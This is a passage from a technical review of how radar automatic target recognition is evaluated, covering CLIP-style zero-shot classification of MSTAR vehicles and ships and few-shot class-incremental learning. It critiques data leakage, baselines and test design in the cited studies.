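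The SAMPLE test also leaves out the mixed case, in which nine vehicles have measured training images and a tenth has only simulated ones. Every measured chip in training would show one of the nine, so the network could learn that a measured chip is never the tenth vehicle. Shaya found a similar effect with viewing angles in the partial-library experiment. A tester could check whether the network learns this by training it on both kinds of image for nine SAMPLE vehicles and only simulated images for the tenth, then repeating the test with each of the other vehicles as the tenth.

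### Naming a vehicle from text

Most models that name objects from text follow CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. During training, the model processes a batch of $N$ images with their captions. With $v_i$ for the features of image $i$ and $t_j$ for those of caption $j$, the error for image $i$ is

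$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes close matches. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. Reducing the error moves each image towards its own caption and away from the others.

The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a radar image of a T-72 tank", and the model identifies a vehicle by picking the sentence whose features are closest to the chip's. Adding a class requires only another sentence. But the sentence helps only if training has linked its words to something visible in a radar image. A description such as "tracked vehicle with a turret and a long gun" might therefore help more than the designation "2S1", which gives no hint of what that howitzer looks like.

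#### Results on radar vehicles and ships

In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained SARCLIP, a model of this kind, on about 280,000 radar images with 1.4 million captions. They made most of the captions by inserting class names from existing datasets into standard sentences. Such a caption is a class label in sentence form, so a model trained on images of T-72s captioned this way has had ordinary supervised training on that class.

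For the zero-shot tests, Ma and colleagues removed the corresponding data from the training set. Before testing on MSTAR, for instance, they removed MSTAR, SAMPLE and the simulated vehicles of SARSIM. This excludes the obvious sources of labelled MSTAR vehicles, but some MSTAR images may have remained in SARDet-100K, a collection of detection datasets that is also part of the training set. One of those datasets, SIVED, contains MSTAR images, and they don't mention removing it.

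The published scores are top-5 accuracies, meaning that an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. For the last row, we assume that the FUSAR-Ship test uses all 15 of the dataset's main ship classes.

| Model | Images in training | MSTAR, 10 classes | SAR-VSA, 25 classes | FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | web photographs | 48.5% | 19.5% | 57.9% |
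| RemoteCLIP | mainly optical aerial and satellite images | 60.1% | 18.6% | 40.4% |
| SAR-RS-CLIP | radar images added | 51.7% | 35.6% | 74.5% |
| SARCLIP (Jiang and colleagues) | radar images added | 53.2% | 30.8% | 66.6% |
| SARCLIP (Ma and colleagues) | optical, then radar images | 60.5% | 40.8% | 86.1% |
| Five random guesses | – | 50% | 20% | 33% |

The 60.5% on MSTAR is barely a positive result. Five of the ten vehicles have 274 test chips each, so a program that listed those five for every chip would score

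$$\frac{5\times274}{2{,}425}=56.5\%.$$

RemoteCLIP, without the radar captions, did almost as well as SARCLIP. The gains from radar training are clearer on SAR-VSA, a mixture of vehicles, ships and aircraft. Some of that gain could come from telling ships from vehicles, because a model that can narrow the 25 classes to one broad group is much more likely to include the right class in its five guesses. On FUSAR-Ship, common classes may inflate the 86.1%, and balanced top-1 accuracy would show by how much.

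The weak point seems to be the link between words and images more than the image features. When Ma and colleagues kept the image network fixed and trained a linear classifier on labelled MSTAR chips, SARCLIP classified 86.6% of the test chips correctly, and even OpenCLIP reached 79.5%. So both models' features contained much of the information needed to tell the vehicles apart, but matching images to class names didn't make use of it.

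Tuning may also have raised the zero-shot scores. The final model averages the weights of an optical model and a radar model, and Ma and colleagues compared the accuracy of different mixing proportions on the same test datasets. They don't describe using separate data to choose the proportion.

#### The October 2026 comparison

In *Preserving the Manifold*, Underwood, McKechnie and Collins (2026) argue that radar caption datasets are too small to retrain a CLIP model safely. They kept a radar image network and CLIP's text network fixed, and trained only a small network to translate the radar features into text features. This training needed about 50,000 captioned images, compared with about 430,000 for Jiang and colleagues' SARCLIP.

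On EuroSAT-SAR, which has ten types of land cover, the method's first guess was right 33.4% of the time, compared with 17.8% for SARCLIP, 14.7% for SAR-RS-CLIP and 10% for random guessing. On another land-cover dataset, where an answer counts as correct if it matches any of several labels, the method got 66.3%. Allowing the text network to change during training reduced that to 10.4%, which supports keeping it fixed.

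These results concern farmland and forests, and provide little evidence about vehicles. When Underwood and colleagues switched to an image network pretrained for radar target recognition, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 13.8%, close to chance. A network suited to scenes may similarly fail on vehicles.

"Zero-shot" also has a weaker meaning here, that the method wasn't trained on the test datasets. Its training captions described land-cover scenes and probably used words such as "forest" and "urban", so the test measures how well the method transfers to a new dataset more than whether it can name a new class. To test new classes, the experimenters would have to remove every caption that names or describes those classes from the training data, along with the images.

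#### Checking what a model has already seen

CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of test images. They found a median overlap of 2.2% across their test datasets and compared accuracy with and without the copies. This check detects repeated images, but a model can also benefit from training on different images of the same kind.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) measured that benefit by training CLIP models only on natural photographs. Their relative accuracy was about 1.0 on other natural photographs but about 0.4 on most sets of drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles had come from examples of those styles in its training data. Similarly, if the exact MSTAR test chips were removed from a radar model's training data, other chips of the same vehicles would still help it a great deal.

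Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, consider some overlap between pretraining and benchmark data inevitable in radar, because the field has few public datasets and uses them for both. Their November 2026 review compares published results for 116 models. Vision-language models built for radar did not significantly outperform models trained on a mixture of radar and other remote-sensing images. The reviewers attribute this largely to the shortage of labelled radar data.

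#### General vision-language models

General models can answer questions about an image without a fixed list of classes. *XLSAR-Bench*, another benchmark from November 2026, tests how well such models understand extremely large radar images. A good score on it wouldn't show how well a model names the vehicle in a ready-made chip.

MSTAR would be a poor choice for testing whether a model trained on web data can recognize a class that has no measured training images. MSTAR images have been public since the 1990s and appear with vehicle names in many papers, so the model may have learned from them. Newly collected, unpublished images would avoid this problem.

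Some radar systems use a general model but still have labelled examples of every class. Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on labelled MSTAR chips to answer questions about the vehicles. *SAR-RAG* (2026) adds a searchable database of labelled chips, from which the model retrieves similar examples before answering. A user might add a vehicle by storing a few labelled chips, without retraining, but the system would still be learning from examples, even though it answers in sentences.

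### Adding classes one at a time

An ordinary few-shot test gives the recognizer all its classes at once. Few-shot class-incremental learning instead starts with some well-covered classes and adds others later. Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning for Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used this procedure on MSTAR:

1. Train on four vehicles with plenty of labelled chips.
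2. Add one vehicle from five labelled chips, without access to the earlier training chips.
3. Test on all the vehicles added so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the recognizer has ten vehicles.

The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. If the network trains only on five chips of a new vehicle, training adjusts its weights solely to raise that vehicle's score. The same weights produce the features of the older vehicles, and without older chips in training, nothing corrects the damage to those features.

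The table gives accuracy on all vehicles known at each stage, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | 4 vehicles | 5 vehicles | 7 vehicles | 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 99.5% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 52.1% |
| S3C | 99.7% | 89.4% | 80.2% | 63.8% |
| ODF | 99.7% | 91.9% | 83.5% | 64.8% |
| DILHyFS (Karantaidis and colleagues) | 94.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 83.6% |

#### How the best method limits forgetting

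DILHyFS trains its image network on the first four vehicles and then adds vehicles by updating only a simple classifier. A fixed random transformation first expands each chip's features into a list $h$ of 10,000 numbers. The method keeps two running sums over all the chips so far: $G$, which records how these numbers vary together, and $C$, which records how they relate to the class labels. The classifier's weights are

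$$P=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. A new vehicle adds to the sums and removes nothing from them. As long as the features stay fixed, the classifier is the same as if all the chips had been available at once.

Karantaidis and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using held-back chips of the first four vehicles and kept it fixed afterward, so tuning it required no extra images of the new vehicles. They acknowledge that the method starts with lower accuracy than its rivals, and that its features may not suit new classes from very different datasets. In another test, which later added ships and aircraft, the method's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.7%, while two older methods finished at 55.3% and 53.2%.

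The ban on keeping old chips deserves some scepticism. It is usually meant to save storage and retraining, but all 2,747 MSTAR training chips would take only about 45 megabytes at 128 by 128 pixels and one byte per pixel, while the matrix $G$, with 100 million entries at four bytes each, takes about 400 megabytes. The ban makes more sense when the original images are secret or belong to another organization. Otherwise, a fair comparison would include a recognizer that keeps the old chips and retrains.

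#### Forgetting or failing to learn

The fall in overall accuracy mixes two problems: losing old vehicles and never learning the new ones properly. With ten equally common vehicles, final accuracy is

$$A=\frac{4A_{\text{old}}+6A_{\text{new}}}{10}.$$

If iCaRL had forgotten nothing and still recognized 99.5% of the first four vehicles' chips, its final score of 52.1% would mean about 20% accuracy on the six new vehicles. If it had forgotten a lot, its accuracy on the new ones would be higher. If DILHyFS had forgotten nothing, its accuracy on the new vehicles would be about 76%. Reporting accuracy separately for old and new vehicles would show whether more errors come from forgetting the old ones or failing to learn the new ones.

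The usual summary is the drop from the first accuracy to the last, which also favors methods that start with low accuracy. In *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 17 radar classes and added seven aircraft one at a time. Their method's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.5%, a drop of 23.2 points. The accuracy of a competing method, PriViLege, dropped by only 6.3 points, but it started at 81.1% and finished lower, at 74.8%.

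The order of the classes also affects the intermediate scores. When Karantaidis and colleagues used a different order, DILHyFS scored 95.9% after the first addition instead of 80.2%, although both sequences ended near 84%. Zhang and colleagues added the aircraft in one fixed order, and the five methods finished between 71.6% and 76.5%. They would need to test several orders to tell whether the best method's 1-point lead over the second-best is real.

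#### Whether the added classes were new

The six vehicles added in the MSTAR test were new to the network in a fairly strict sense, since its pretraining used only ordinary photographs. However, the five examples came from the same collection as the test chips, and the 88-by-88-pixel crops left some ground visible. A network could partly recognize a new vehicle by the ground around it, so this test needs the same background controls as any other MSTAR test.

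In the aircraft test, the network first learned to classify 28 types of aircraft in optical images. These included the Cessna 208, AT402 and F-4, three of the seven aircraft it later learned from radar, so only their radar images were new to it. The method paired radar and optical classes at random, so it didn't directly use the matching names, but its image network may still have learned useful shapes from those aircraft. Repeating the optical training without them would measure the effect.

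Neither study tests the recognizer on vehicles that have not yet been added. After the first addition in the MSTAR test, the recognizer knows five of the ten vehicles, and the test chips show only those five. DILHyFS always picks the class with the highest score, so it would label each of the other five as a known vehicle. Including all ten vehicles in the test chips from the start, with "unknown" as the correct answer for those not yet added, would test rejection and learning together without any new data.
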